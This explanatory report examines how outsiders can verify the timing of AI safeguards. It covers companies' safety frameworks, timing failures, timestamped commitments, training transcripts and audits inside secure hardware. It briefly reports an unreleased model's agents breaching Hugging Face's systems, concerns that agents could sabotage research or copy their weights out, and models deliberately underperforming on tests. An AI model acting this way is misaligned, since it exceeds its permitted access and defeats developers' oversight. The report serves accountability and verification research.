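# Checking whether AI safeguards were in place before training and release

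## What companies have promised about the timing of safeguards

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability when it is built. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI are among the companies that build them. The skills that let such a model repair software or explain a laboratory procedure can also help someone break into a network or grow a pathogen, so developers add safeguards, which are measures that lower the risk from a model. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests, and misuse filters catch some of what gets through. Monitoring lets staff see what the model is doing and stop it, and isolation cuts it off from the internet or other systems. Security controls protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run elsewhere.

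Many developers now publish a safety framework, a policy that sets out which capabilities call for which safeguards, and when. Timing matters separately from quality because a company could switch on an excellent filter a week after launch, or have a weak one running months before it.

Timing rules depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that trigger a duty to have stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a typical threshold, under which a model has "High" biological and chemical capability if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The framework defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and compares the model's help with what that person could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021.

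OpenAI's testers check for this ability by asking the model about each stage of making a biological weapon, including how to fix laboratory work that has gone wrong. They use a version of the model that almost never refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI treats one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do and weighs the results with other evidence before it makes a determination, which is a recorded decision that the model has reached a threshold or that the company cannot rule this out.

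### The three gated steps

A rule about the timing of safeguards has to name the step that must wait for them. Companies have set such rules for three steps, called gated steps here: further training of the model, internal use by the company's staff or systems, and release.

Release is an obvious point at which to check safeguards, since it puts the model in the hands of people the company does not know. Car makers crash-test their cars before selling them for much the same reason. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, agreed in January 2025 that testing before release is probably necessary, but argued that a regime centred on such testing suits products that mainly endanger the consumer. A powerful model can harm people who never use it, even while its existence is still secret.

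METR was concerned about internal use partly because an employee with access to an unreleased model might misuse it for ideological or practical reasons. It was also concerned about the model itself. Developers run models as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and an agent pursuing goals that nobody intended might sabotage research or copy its own weights off the company's hardware. Tests that begin after internal use has started come too late to guard against either danger.

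The case for requiring safeguards before further training is mainly that model weights can be stolen. A company can end the risks from public or internal use of a model by stopping that use. But METR pointed out that stopping a training run doesn't end the risk of theft, because the weights already exist. Models can also misbehave during training. METR compared this with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strict security duties apply long before deployment.

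An incident in 2026 supported part of this argument. An unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the agents responsible were running a test of hacking skill at the time. A check required only before release would not have stopped them. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI said that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the breach. If so, suitable protections existed, but the company had attached them to a later step than the one where the harm occurred. It paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to harden its training systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) accepted that the risks of developing and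 testing models internally grow with the models' capability. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was sorting the company's safeguards under nearly the same three steps: research, internal deployment and external deployment.

Companies' frameworks differ in whether they set conditions for halting deployment, development or both. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the published frameworks of twelve companies, and finds conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Six companies had both: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi. Amazon, Naver and xAI had a condition for deployment alone, Magic and NVIDIA had one for development alone, and Cohere had neither. G42's framework required it to restrict deployment if it could not reach the necessary level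 of protection against misuse, and to pause further development if it could not reach the necessary level of security. METR's comparison has no separate heading for internal use.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's April 2025 framework has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if it opens a new route to severe harm with no ready precedent. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human help.

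The company gave the timing rule in brief when it announced the new version, in OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). A system at High must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deployment. A system at Critical must have them during development as well. The framework itself has more detailed conditions, which vary by the type of danger:

| Level and category | During development | Before internal use | Before release |
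|---|---|---|---|
| High, biological and chemical | Security controls | None listed | Safeguards against misuse |
| High, cybersecurity | Security controls | Safeguards against a misaligned model, for large-scale use | Safeguards against misuse |
| High, AI self-improvement | Security controls | None listed | None listed beyond the general rule |
| Critical, all categories | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard | Safeguards already due during development | Safeguards already due during development |

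A misaligned model is one that acts on aims its developers did not intend. The requirements at the High level apply before release as well as at release. The company must have security controls in place while it is still building the model, and in cybersecurity it must also meet a requirement before its own staff use the model on a large scale.

Two features of the wording make OpenAI's rule harder to apply. Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk by a given moment, so checking compliance means judging how well they work as well as when they were in place. A filter that is running on launch day but does not work well enough fails the test. OpenAI also states the Critical rule in two ways. It promises in the body of the framework to have safeguards during development, but in the list of conditions it promises to halt until it has "specified" what would meet a Critical standard, which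 it could do some time before meeting that standard.

In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical model and expected to update the framework again before any model reached that level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model called Astra, the first candidate for that level. It paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it released the model as GPT‑6 Astra on 3 September. By then the company had said that it was rewriting the framework.

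### Anthropic's earlier rule and its interim measures

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, took a different approach in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). This version took effect in May 2025 and applied until the company rewrote the policy in February 2026. Each level had a Deployment Standard to prevent misuse by customers and employees, and a Security Standard to prevent theft of the model's weights. All models had to meet ASL-2. A model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons had to meet both ASL-3 standards. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below that threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

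The Security Standard governed training. Anthropic promised that once one model required ASL-3 security, it would not train others of equal or greater capability without it, and would pause training if a model reached that capability before that security was in place. Anthropic considered meeting the Security Standard enough for training to continue, even if it had not met the Deployment Standard. This fits METR's reasoning about theft, but it leaves most of the protection against misuse to a later step.

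Anthropic did not promise to stop immediately if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that the company could not put in place at once. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of the policy, could instead approve interim measures that were quicker or simpler but gave "the same level of assurance". For a model already in use, they might block some of its answers, hand dangerous subjects to a weaker model, or make the automated monitoring more sensitive. For security, they might move the weights to an isolated network. If such measures fell short, Anthropic would withdraw the model or, where the problem was security, delete its weights. It expected to need these stronger restrictions rarely.

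Under this clause, the absence of a particular ASL-3 safeguard on launch day would not show that Anthropic had broken its promise, since an approved substitute might have been running in its place. To identify a breach, an outsider would also need to know whether the two officers had approved a substitute, when they did so, and why they thought it equally strong. The clause required the officers to share their plan with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, but it did not require them to tell the public.

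OpenAI's framework has a different kind of exception. If a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that this does not meaningfully raise the overall risk and its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly, so if it follows its own terms, outsiders can tell when it has used the exception.

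### Public pledges and legal duties

Companies have also made promises jointly. In July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including a promise to test their systems before release. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and METR counted four more signatories by December 2025. The signatories agreed to publish frameworks for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Neither pledge carries a penalty for breaking it. Anthropic and OpenAI have each reported on their own efforts. Anthropic described its policy as helping to satisfy both pledges, and OpenAI (2025) issued a progress report on its summit commitments shortly before the next summit, in Paris.

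Some duties have since become law, in the European Union from August 2025 and in California from January 2026. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that describes how they review their safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

### Dates that only the company knows

Checking any of these promises requires at least three dates: when the company made its determination, when the safeguards began to work, and when the company took the step that depended on them. The date of a public release is easy to find, but companies usually don't announce when they begin training a model or using it internally. METR objected that companies that develop models in secret expose the public to risks without its knowledge or consent.

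Companies' published documents narrow this gap only a little. OpenAI promised to disclose test results and its reasoning for major deployments, with redactions where necessary, and to record the decisions of its internal safety group. Employees may ask for a summary of that group's recommendations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which describes how the company meets its duties under Californian and European rules, applies to models it has released and only "in some cases" to models in internal use. Outsiders occasionally get more access. Wiblin (2026) describes a tester who spent three weeks inside Anthropic for a METR project to measure the danger of models that were still secret and in use at a single company.

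Otherwise the public learns only what the company chooses to disclose. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late under its own policy, a lapse that outsiders had no evident way to detect. The date of the determination on Astra is known because OpenAI announced it, though the company's accounts differ slightly. OpenAI wrote on 7 August that it had reached its conclusion "last night", but later gave the date as 7 August. In its 1 September announcement, OpenAI did not say when the protections needed for release were ready. It wrote only that it had strengthened and tested them over "the past several weeks".

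## What it takes to prove that a safeguard came first

Checking whether a safeguard came first requires at least the dates of the determination, the safeguard and the gated step. A fuller check also requires the date the model actually reached the threshold, which may be weeks before anyone noticed, and the date the company published the document describing the model's risks.

### Five dates and who can see them

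| Event | What fixes its date | Who can observe it |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold reached | The model first has the dangerous ability, whether or not anyone has tested for it | Nobody directly; testers can only place it between two tests |
| Determination made | The company records that the model has reached the threshold, or that it cannot rule this out | The people who decide, and anyone they tell |
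| Safeguard working | The safeguard runs everywhere the rule requires, and the company has evidence that it is strong enough | Engineers and security staff; outsiders can probe only the public product |
| Gated step taken | Training starts or continues, staff begin to use the model, or the company releases it | Everyone, for a release; usually only staff, for training and internal use |
| Document published | The system card or risk report becomes available to the public | Everyone |

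The date a safeguard started working needs the most care, because a safeguard can run in one place and be missing in another. In August 2026 OpenAI explained that its monitoring had concentrated on internal deployments of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. It had not covered every training run or other use of a model that involved tools. Until that changed, whether monitoring was in place on a given day depended on the run.

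Some of these dates are hard to see even from inside the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines how a reviewer could check whether a company follows its framework, not whether the framework is good enough. It lists senior managers, board members and employees with limited visibility among those who may not know whether the company complies. It also sorts the evidence a reviewer might use into four kinds, which help establish different dates. Structural records, such as published policies, establish which rule applied on a given day. Procedural records include internal reports, where a reviewer would look for the determination. Operational records, such as staff interviews, help show whether people followed the procedure. Technical evidence, such as code, system logs and monitoring systems, best shows when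 a safeguard or training run started.

### Five ways to get the order wrong

The most obvious failure is a late safeguard, where the company takes the gated step before the safeguard for it works. A late determination is harder to spot. The company has good evidence that the model has reached the threshold but puts off recording it, which delays every duty that runs from the determination. Anthropic's policy has included such a duty since its 2026 rewrite. Under the July 2026 version, once the company determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. If it made that determination three weeks late, it could publish the analysis three weeks later than it should have and still meet the 30-day deadline.

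Publishing a document after the step it should have accompanied takes away the public's chance to object in time, though it doesn't make the model more dangerous. The facts in a document can also be older than its publication date. Anthropic's periodic Risk Reports describe its models and safeguards as they stood on a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication, so a reader who wants to know what was running on launch day has to check the coverage date.

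An outside test is late if the evaluator gets access to the model, or delivers its findings, when the company can no longer act on the findings before the step. The test may still be useful for the next model.

The company may also change the rule before the step so that the step no longer breaks it. Outsiders can see this more easily than most of the other failures if the company keeps its old policies online. Anthropic lists past versions with their effective dates and a marked-up comparison. It has also promised to publish each new version on or before the day it takes effect, though this means a new rule can apply on the day the public first sees it. It issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, so anyone checking a step from that period needs to know which one applied.

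Changing a rule isn't a breach in itself. Much of OpenAI's framework dates back to 2023, as Axios noted when the company began rewriting it, and a rule that old may fit current models badly. The content of the change matters, and so does what the company knew when it made the change. On 14 May 2025, for example, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 Security Standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights against sophisticated insiders or any employee compromised by a state. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders. Anthropic argued that the dangers behind the standard did not warrant protection against either group. Readers can assess that argument from the published text, but they would need the date of Anthropic's determination, which the text doesn't give, to tell whether the company already knew that a coming model would need the stricter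 protection.

A company can keep one promise about timing while breaking others. Suppose a company has promised to have safeguards in place before large-scale internal use of any model at the threshold, to have them in place before release, and to publish a system card on release day.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A test finds the model below the threshold |
| 5 | Staff begin using the model on a large scale |
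| 28 | The next test finds the model at the threshold, and the company records its determination |
| 38 | Safeguards start working, for staff and on the public product |
| 45 | The company releases the model |
| 59 | The company publishes the system card |

The company can truthfully announce that its safeguards were working a week before release, but it still broke its promise on internal use, because staff kept using the model without them for ten days after the determination. If the model had already reached the threshold by day 5, they used it without safeguards for 33 days. The system card also came out two weeks late. Someone who knew only the two public dates, day 45 for the release and day 59 for the card, could tell that the card was late but not that staff had used the model without safeguards, which was the more dangerous failure.

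### How long a model can go without safeguards

The uncertainty about internal use in this example comes from the 28 days between tests. If the last test below the threshold was on day *a*, the first test at or above it was on day *b*, and safeguards started on day *s*, then the model reached the threshold on some unknown day *c*, after *a* and no later than *b*. It then went without safeguards for *s* − *c* days, which is at least *s* − *b* and less than *s* − *a*. With the numbers above, that is at least 10 days and less than 38.

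The upper limit of 38 days is the 28 days between tests plus the 10 days the company took to respond. Testing every 14 days would lower it to 24 days, while putting safeguards in place twice as fast would lower it only to 33. A company that wants to shorten the gap should therefore look first at the longer of the two periods.

The true gap can be longer than it looks for two reasons. First, *a* has to be the day testers copied the model. If they need a week to run the tests and write them up while training continues, a result that arrives on day 7 describes the model as it was on day 0. Second, tests can miss an ability the model already has, which is why OpenAI treats them as a lower bound. If the model reached the threshold before *a* for this reason, even *s* − *a* is too short.

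Real intervals have been longer than 28 days. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, called for comprehensive assessments every three months. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with an assessment after six months of accumulated improvements to a trained model, or after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with gains in training efficiency. The company had found that the three-month cycle led its teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. With a ten-day response, three months between tests allow a gap of about 100 days and six months allow about 190, unless the rise in compute triggers a test sooner. The company accepted this longer possible gap in exchange for more thorough tests, which are less likely to miss a danger.

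A company can largely avoid this problem at release by no longer changing the model, testing that exact version, and waiting for the safeguards before it launches. The gap is mostly a danger during training and internal use, which usually continue while the tests run.

A company can shorten the gap with a safety margin, which means acting when a model reaches a warning level set *m* days of progress below the real threshold. A model that was under the warning level on day *a* can't reach the threshold before day *a* + *m*, so the longest possible gap falls to *s* − *a* − *m*. In the invented case, a 20-day margin leaves a gap of up to 18 days, and a 38-day margin leaves none. These figures depend on a forecast of how fast the model will improve. If it improves twice as fast as expected, the 38-day margin lasts only 19 days, and the model could go without safeguards for the other 19.

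Anthropic's experience suggests that such forecasts are difficult. Its 2023 policy had a sixfold buffer. Anthropic dropped the buffer in October 2024 because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to determine how large one should be. Its May 2025 policy required that a model be "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That standard leaves room for judgment, but an outsider can't convert it into a number of days.

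A "cannot rule out" rule also saves time, because the company has to act once it can no longer exclude the danger, without waiting to confirm it. With Astra, OpenAI reached that point more than three weeks before it confirmed the Critical rating. If the invented company had spent another 25 days confirming its day 28 result before starting work on safeguards, the safeguards would have taken effect on day 63, and the possible gap would have grown from 38 days to 63. The drawback is that some models will get expensive safeguards they didn't need. The rule also doesn't help during the interval between tests, because a company that hasn't tested recently may have no reason to doubt that its model is safe.

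### Three hard cases

Suppose a company switches on a misuse filter an hour before launch. That would satisfy a rule that only requires a filter to be running. A rule like OpenAI's also depends on how well the filter works, and an hour is too short to find that out, so whether the company met the rule depends on what it did earlier. It would have good grounds for relying on the filter if it had already spent a month attacking it on a test copy of the product. If testing began only after launch, the filter might turn out to be good, but the company had no basis for saying so when it released the model. An hour also leaves little time to catch ordinary mistakes, such as a filter that covers the company's own app but not the interface that other businesses use to reach the model.

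If a danger is discovered after release, the model may have reached the threshold only after launch, because users gave it new tools or found better ways of prompting it. If the model had the ability all along, whether safeguards were required before release depends on the wording of the rule. OpenAI's 2025 release rule applies to models that "reach" the High threshold, which on a literal reading includes a model whose ability nobody has yet noticed. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised to act promptly where "we determine" that a model needs stronger safeguards, so that duty began when the company made that decision.

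Tying the duty to a determination is fairer to a careful company, which can't act on a danger it doesn't know about. It also gives a careless company a reason not to look for dangers. A reviewer would therefore want to know what evidence the company had before release. If the company failed to act on worrying results, or skipped a test that its own policy required, the determination was late. If no test available at the time would have revealed the danger, the company didn't act late, even though people used the model without the safeguards it needed.

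In the third case, the company tested the safeguard on an earlier version of the model, partly because early testing leaves time to fix what testers find. OpenAI told the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside red teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses, worked on GPT-4o before launch. They had several months with snapshots from different stages of training, some with less mature safeguards than others. The released model may behave differently from the versions they attacked.

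How far an earlier test result still applies depends partly on the safeguard. Refusal training is part of the model's weights, so any later training can weaken it. A separate filter that screens questions and answers is more likely to keep working with a newer model, unless that model produces dangerous answers of a kind the filter has not been exposed to. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its system. It proposes that each finding state the assumptions behind it and lapse automatically when they no longer hold. A company relying on an old test would then have to list what had changed since and repeat any parts of the test that the changes might have affected.

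### Timestamped records

All of these judgments need dates, and the company usually supplies them. Cryptography offers a cheap way to make some of those dates hard to fake. Suppose a company wants to be able to prove, after a launch, that it already had a favourable test report on its filter beforehand, without publishing the report. It could proceed as follows:

1. The company saves the report in a fixed format, since even an extra space would spoil the later comparison.
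2. It adds a long random number and puts both through a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string called a hash. A change to the report would produce a different hash.
3. It sends only the hash to an independent timestamping service, which adds the time, signs the two together and returns the signed token. An internet standard, RFC 3161, sets out this exchange.
4. The company keeps the report, the random number and the token.
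5. After the launch it gives all three to a reviewer, who recomputes the hash, compares it with the one in the token and checks the service's signature.

*An Evidence Model for Agentic Processes* (2026) traces this technique back to the cryptographers Haber and Stornetta, and notes that US federal agencies may use the SHA-256 hash function for such purposes. The hash in step 2 is what cryptographers call a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) explains that a commitment must be hiding, meaning that it reveals nothing about the report, and binding, meaning that the company can't feasibly find a different report that fits it. The random number makes the commitment hiding. Without it, an outsider could hash the phrases "threshold reached" and "threshold not reached" and see which one matched.

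It matters who keeps the timestamps. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an organisation's own log may expose tampering but still leaves outsiders relying on that organisation. One alternative is a public log where people can add entries but nobody can remove them unnoticed. Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that identify websites, works this way. It uses a Merkle tree, which combines hashes of the entries in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single hash at the top depends on every entry.

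A timestamp proves that a file existed by a certain time and has not changed since, but not that its contents were true. A company could timestamp a false test report, or the settings of a filter that it never switched on. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) makes the same distinction in a small study of reinforcement learning. Its checks linked the training records in a chain of hashes and replayed every recorded step. They could establish that nobody had altered the records afterwards, but not that the program had written accurate records in the first place. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which a separate platform runs the training and signs hashes of the files as it goes, so that the developer doesn't write its own record. The prototype handles simple classification and regression tasks, which are far less complex than training a frontier model.

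A dishonest company could also timestamp two reports, one finding that the filter works and one that it fails, and later reveal whichever suited it. That would be much harder if an outsider kept a numbered list of the company's commitments and could insist on opening all of them.

A timestamp proves only that a file existed by a certain date, so it works better for some gated steps than for others. It is enough for a release, because the launch date is public and a token with an earlier date proves that the report came first. For internal use, the company would have to show that nobody had used the model before the safeguard was working. A timestamped memo announcing that internal use begins today is no evidence that nobody used the model earlier.

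Hashes can also help with the problem of earlier versions. If a tester and a company each hash the model's weights, they can tell whether the company released exactly the model that the tester examined. If the hashes differ, they can't tell from the hashes whether the change matters, because even a trivial edit produces a different hash. Matching hashes also don't show whether the model is good. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists it as a misconception that recording a model's origins on a blockchain makes the model trustworthy.

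It also matters whether the company commits to a model before it sees the auditor's test data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes a certification procedure in which the company sees the data first, so it could prepare a model that does well on that test.

### Training transcripts

Showing that a training run did not start too early requires evidence about what a company's chips were doing. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that the specialised chips used to train large models should keep a record of their own activity. At random moments, built-in software would pause the chip, copy the part of the model's weights then in memory, and store a hash of it where the owner couldn't alter it. If the timing were predictable, the owner could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

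The company would keep a training transcript containing the data in the order it was used, the settings of the run, and checkpoints (copies of the full weights saved during training). An inspector who found a hash on a chip could demand the transcript that explained it. To check the transcript, the inspector would repeat short stretches of the training and see whether each ended close to the next checkpoint. The match is never exact because of small differences between chips.

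Shavit also suggested a direct way to prove that a training plan came before the weights. The chip would log a hash of the planned data and settings at the start of the run, and hashes of the weights later. The company couldn't easily invent a plan to fit the weights, because it would have to log the plan before knowing what the weights would be.

A transcript of this kind could narrow the testing gap after the event. If the invented company had saved a checkpoint every day, a reviewer could test the one from day 14, then the one from day 7 or day 21, halving the range each time. At most five tests would find the day the model reached the threshold, if its ability had grown steadily. This wouldn't have protected anyone at the time, but it would replace "between 10 and 38 days" with a single figure. Shavit thought that similar snapshots could verify which models a company was running, as well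 as which it was training. That would help to date internal use.

Inspectors would need to check only a sample of chips. Shavit estimates that about 770 chip inspections a year at a company with 100,000 chips would give a 90% chance of finding at least one chip from a very large training run (about 10²⁵ calculations) within 30 days of the run's end. The estimate assumes that each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, so a single chip would give only a rough date for the run.

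Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, tested ways of catching a false transcript without repeating much of the training. They used the fact that language models do unusually well on text they have just seen and then gradually lose that advantage. If a transcript is genuine, each batch of data should therefore leave its strongest trace in the checkpoint saved straight after it. They trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, and saved 18 checkpoints. Checking 1% of the data in each segment was enough to expose transcripts that contained made-up checkpoints, and took an estimated 1.3% of the computation used for the original training. Repeating suspicious segments would take additional computation.

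One way to stop a company from constructing a convenient dataset afterwards is to derive the order of the training data from a hash of that data. Changing a single bit of one example would then reorder the whole dataset, and the new order would no longer fit the checkpoints.

Undisclosed data was harder to detect. When the researchers secretly added data to one segment, the memory check missed it, because an inspector can't check for text that nobody has declared. An unusually large change in the weights revealed the addition, and repeating the segment confirmed it. Both methods would have missed a modest amount of extra data in a few segments. This is a serious weakness for safety, because a small amount of further training can weaken a model's refusals.

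The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its training data along the way, so nobody can fix the order of the data in advance. This limitation matters more now than it did in 2023. The training that OpenAI paused for two weeks in the summer of 2026 was reinforcement learning, and so was the larger run it kept on hold afterwards.

Shavit's scheme had wider gaps, since it did not solve how to check transcripts securely, and many of the chips already sold lacked the security features it needed. An owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, so inspectors would have to look for signs of tampering. Two years later, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still put the logging of weights on chips one to five years away.

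More recent work has kept the basic method of committing to checkpoints and repeating a sample of the training. In *OVIG* (2026), a company that trains a model for a client publishes Merkle-tree hashes of its checkpoints before it learns which stretches of training the checkers will repeat, so it can't tailor its answers. But it publishes the hashes only after training ends, so they establish the checkpoints' order but not their dates. To show whether a safeguard came before a particular stage of training, the company would have to timestamp each checkpoint as it was made.

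Transcripts are also large, and a hash is of little use once the file it was computed from is gone. The evidence package for *ReplayAudit* (2026), a study of how to audit outsourced training, gives the location and hash of 172 large model-state files but doesn't include the files. Readers can check the recorded decisions and recompute the results, but they can't rerun every audit. A reviewer would face the same limit if a frontier company kept only hashes of its checkpoints.

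### Tests inside secure hardware

Transcripts cover how a company made a model. A different technique can prove that a particular model got a particular score on a particular test. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran safety tests inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed section of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or change. This technique suits companies that won't hand over their weights and auditors who don't want to reveal their questions.

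The secure environment starts up from known software and produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that it has done so. The company and the auditor check the attestation, then send in the encrypted model and test. The environment runs the test and produces a single overall result. It signs this result together with hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and publishes the signed statement in a public log. If the log's dates are reliable, anyone can later confirm that this exact model took this exact test before launch. The company can also run the released model in secure hardware, so that each answer comes with proof that it came from the audited version.

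In 2025 the method was slow and expensive. Schnabl and colleagues ran Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B model on ordinary processors. Handling 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) cost $5.80 in the secure environment, $2.61 on similar processors without it, and $0.12 on a graphics chip of the kind normally used for AI. They expected secure graphics chips to cut the extra cost to as little as five times the normal price, but the technology could not yet spread a model over several such chips, as the largest models require.

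The model also had to be compressed to fit into memory. The compressed copy answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the full version. The secure environment can certify that the compressed copy came from the full version, but on a test of dangerous skills, the weaker copy could still score below a threshold that the full version had reached.

Outsiders also have to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon, and researchers have found ways to attack such systems. Running the test on hardware from several makers would make a false result less likely, but a flaw in any one maker's hardware could then leak the model. Even a perfectly secure test can be a poor test, and a model may deliberately underperform on it.

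A design like the one in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) could show that a safeguard was actually running, which a timestamped settings file can't do. The paper describes a system for public agencies that use AI to assess funding applications. An outsider could confirm that secure hardware had loaded the approved model and instructions, that nobody had altered the output, and that a trusted authority had dated the record before any dispute arose. An AI company could include its misuse filter among the approved components. The proof would cover only what happened inside that hardware, so staff could still run the same weights on other machines without a filter. To rule that out, the company would have to account for the rest of its chips.

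## Who signs off inside the company

A timestamp can show when a company recorded its decision to train or release a model. At the large developers, the person who makes that decision usually works for the company or sits on one of its boards. To judge how strong a sign-off is as evidence, an outsider needs to know its date and outcome, what the person saw, whether they could have stopped the training or release, and who appointed them.

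### OpenAI

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, studies the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the decision. The Safety and Security Committee, which consists of board members, oversees the process.

Before a release, staff test the model and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The advisory group reads it and either decides whether the model has reached a threshold or asks for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or testing by outside experts. If the model has reached a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report. This lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, matches each one with safeguards, gives evidence of how well they work, and estimates the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and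 propose changes. It also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, which matters because a model outside the framework doesn't need either report.

The group cannot block a release. OpenAI states that its leadership can decide without the group's participation, and that the group has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the members for one-year terms and chooses the chair, who has the final say within the group. Leadership's listed powers include accepting whatever risk remains, so a chief executive who overruled the group would not break the decision procedure. A member who objected could record the objection, but might not be reappointed.

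Under the legal compliance framework it adopted in May 2026, OpenAI records the group's decisions, why it considers the remaining risk acceptable, and what foreseeable changes would undermine that judgment. Such a record would help a later reviewer because the company commits to its reasons before anyone knows how the release will turn out.

The public sees less, because OpenAI's promise to explain major deployments doesn't cover what the advisory group recommended, when it did so, or whether leadership followed the recommendation. Someone reading a system card therefore can't tell whether the group endorsed or opposed the release.

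In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed a stricter procedure for training, which would make structured safety documentation a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It hopes these documents will eventually become safety cases, the detailed arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu, 2026), a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes how the sign-off would work. A colleague looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

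The result is an odd contrast. One senior reviewer could stop a training run, while the whole advisory group could not stop a release.

Giving several people a veto adds much protection only if they judge independently. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing a fatal flaw. If they judge independently, the probability that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. If all three rely on the same misleading test result, the probability may be little better than 50%. The dissenting report should help with this problem, but OpenAI's reporting lines may make it worse. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* (2026), a newsletter commentary, describes a reorganisation that put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety who reports to the chief research officer. The head of safety would then review training runs that matter to their own managers.

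### Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more authority than any member of OpenAI's advisory group. Under the policy that applied from May 2025 to February 2026, staff wrote a capability report and, where a model needed stronger protection, a safeguards report. OpenAI acknowledges that its two reports parallel these. The officer and the chief executive read Anthropic's reports and made the decision together. Before deployment, they had to share the decision and the reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but they didn't need approval from either. The board did have to approve changes to the policy itself, after consulting the Trust. Employees could also report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously.

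Both people known to have held the office by 2025 were co-founders of the company. Sam McCandlish held it until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, took over. A co-founder has less reason than an ordinary employee to fear being fired for refusing a launch, but also has an unusually large stake in the company's success.

The Trust is further removed from that success, since its members have no financial stake in Anthropic. Its main power is indirect. It selects some of the company's directors, and its founders designed it to select a majority over time. It gained more direct powers on 29 April 2026, when Anthropic authorised it to request outside reviews of the company's Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers. Its approval matters because a company could otherwise pick a sympathetic reviewer. Anthropic also has to brief the Trust regularly. These changes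 let the Trust check the company's account of the risks, but not hold back a model.

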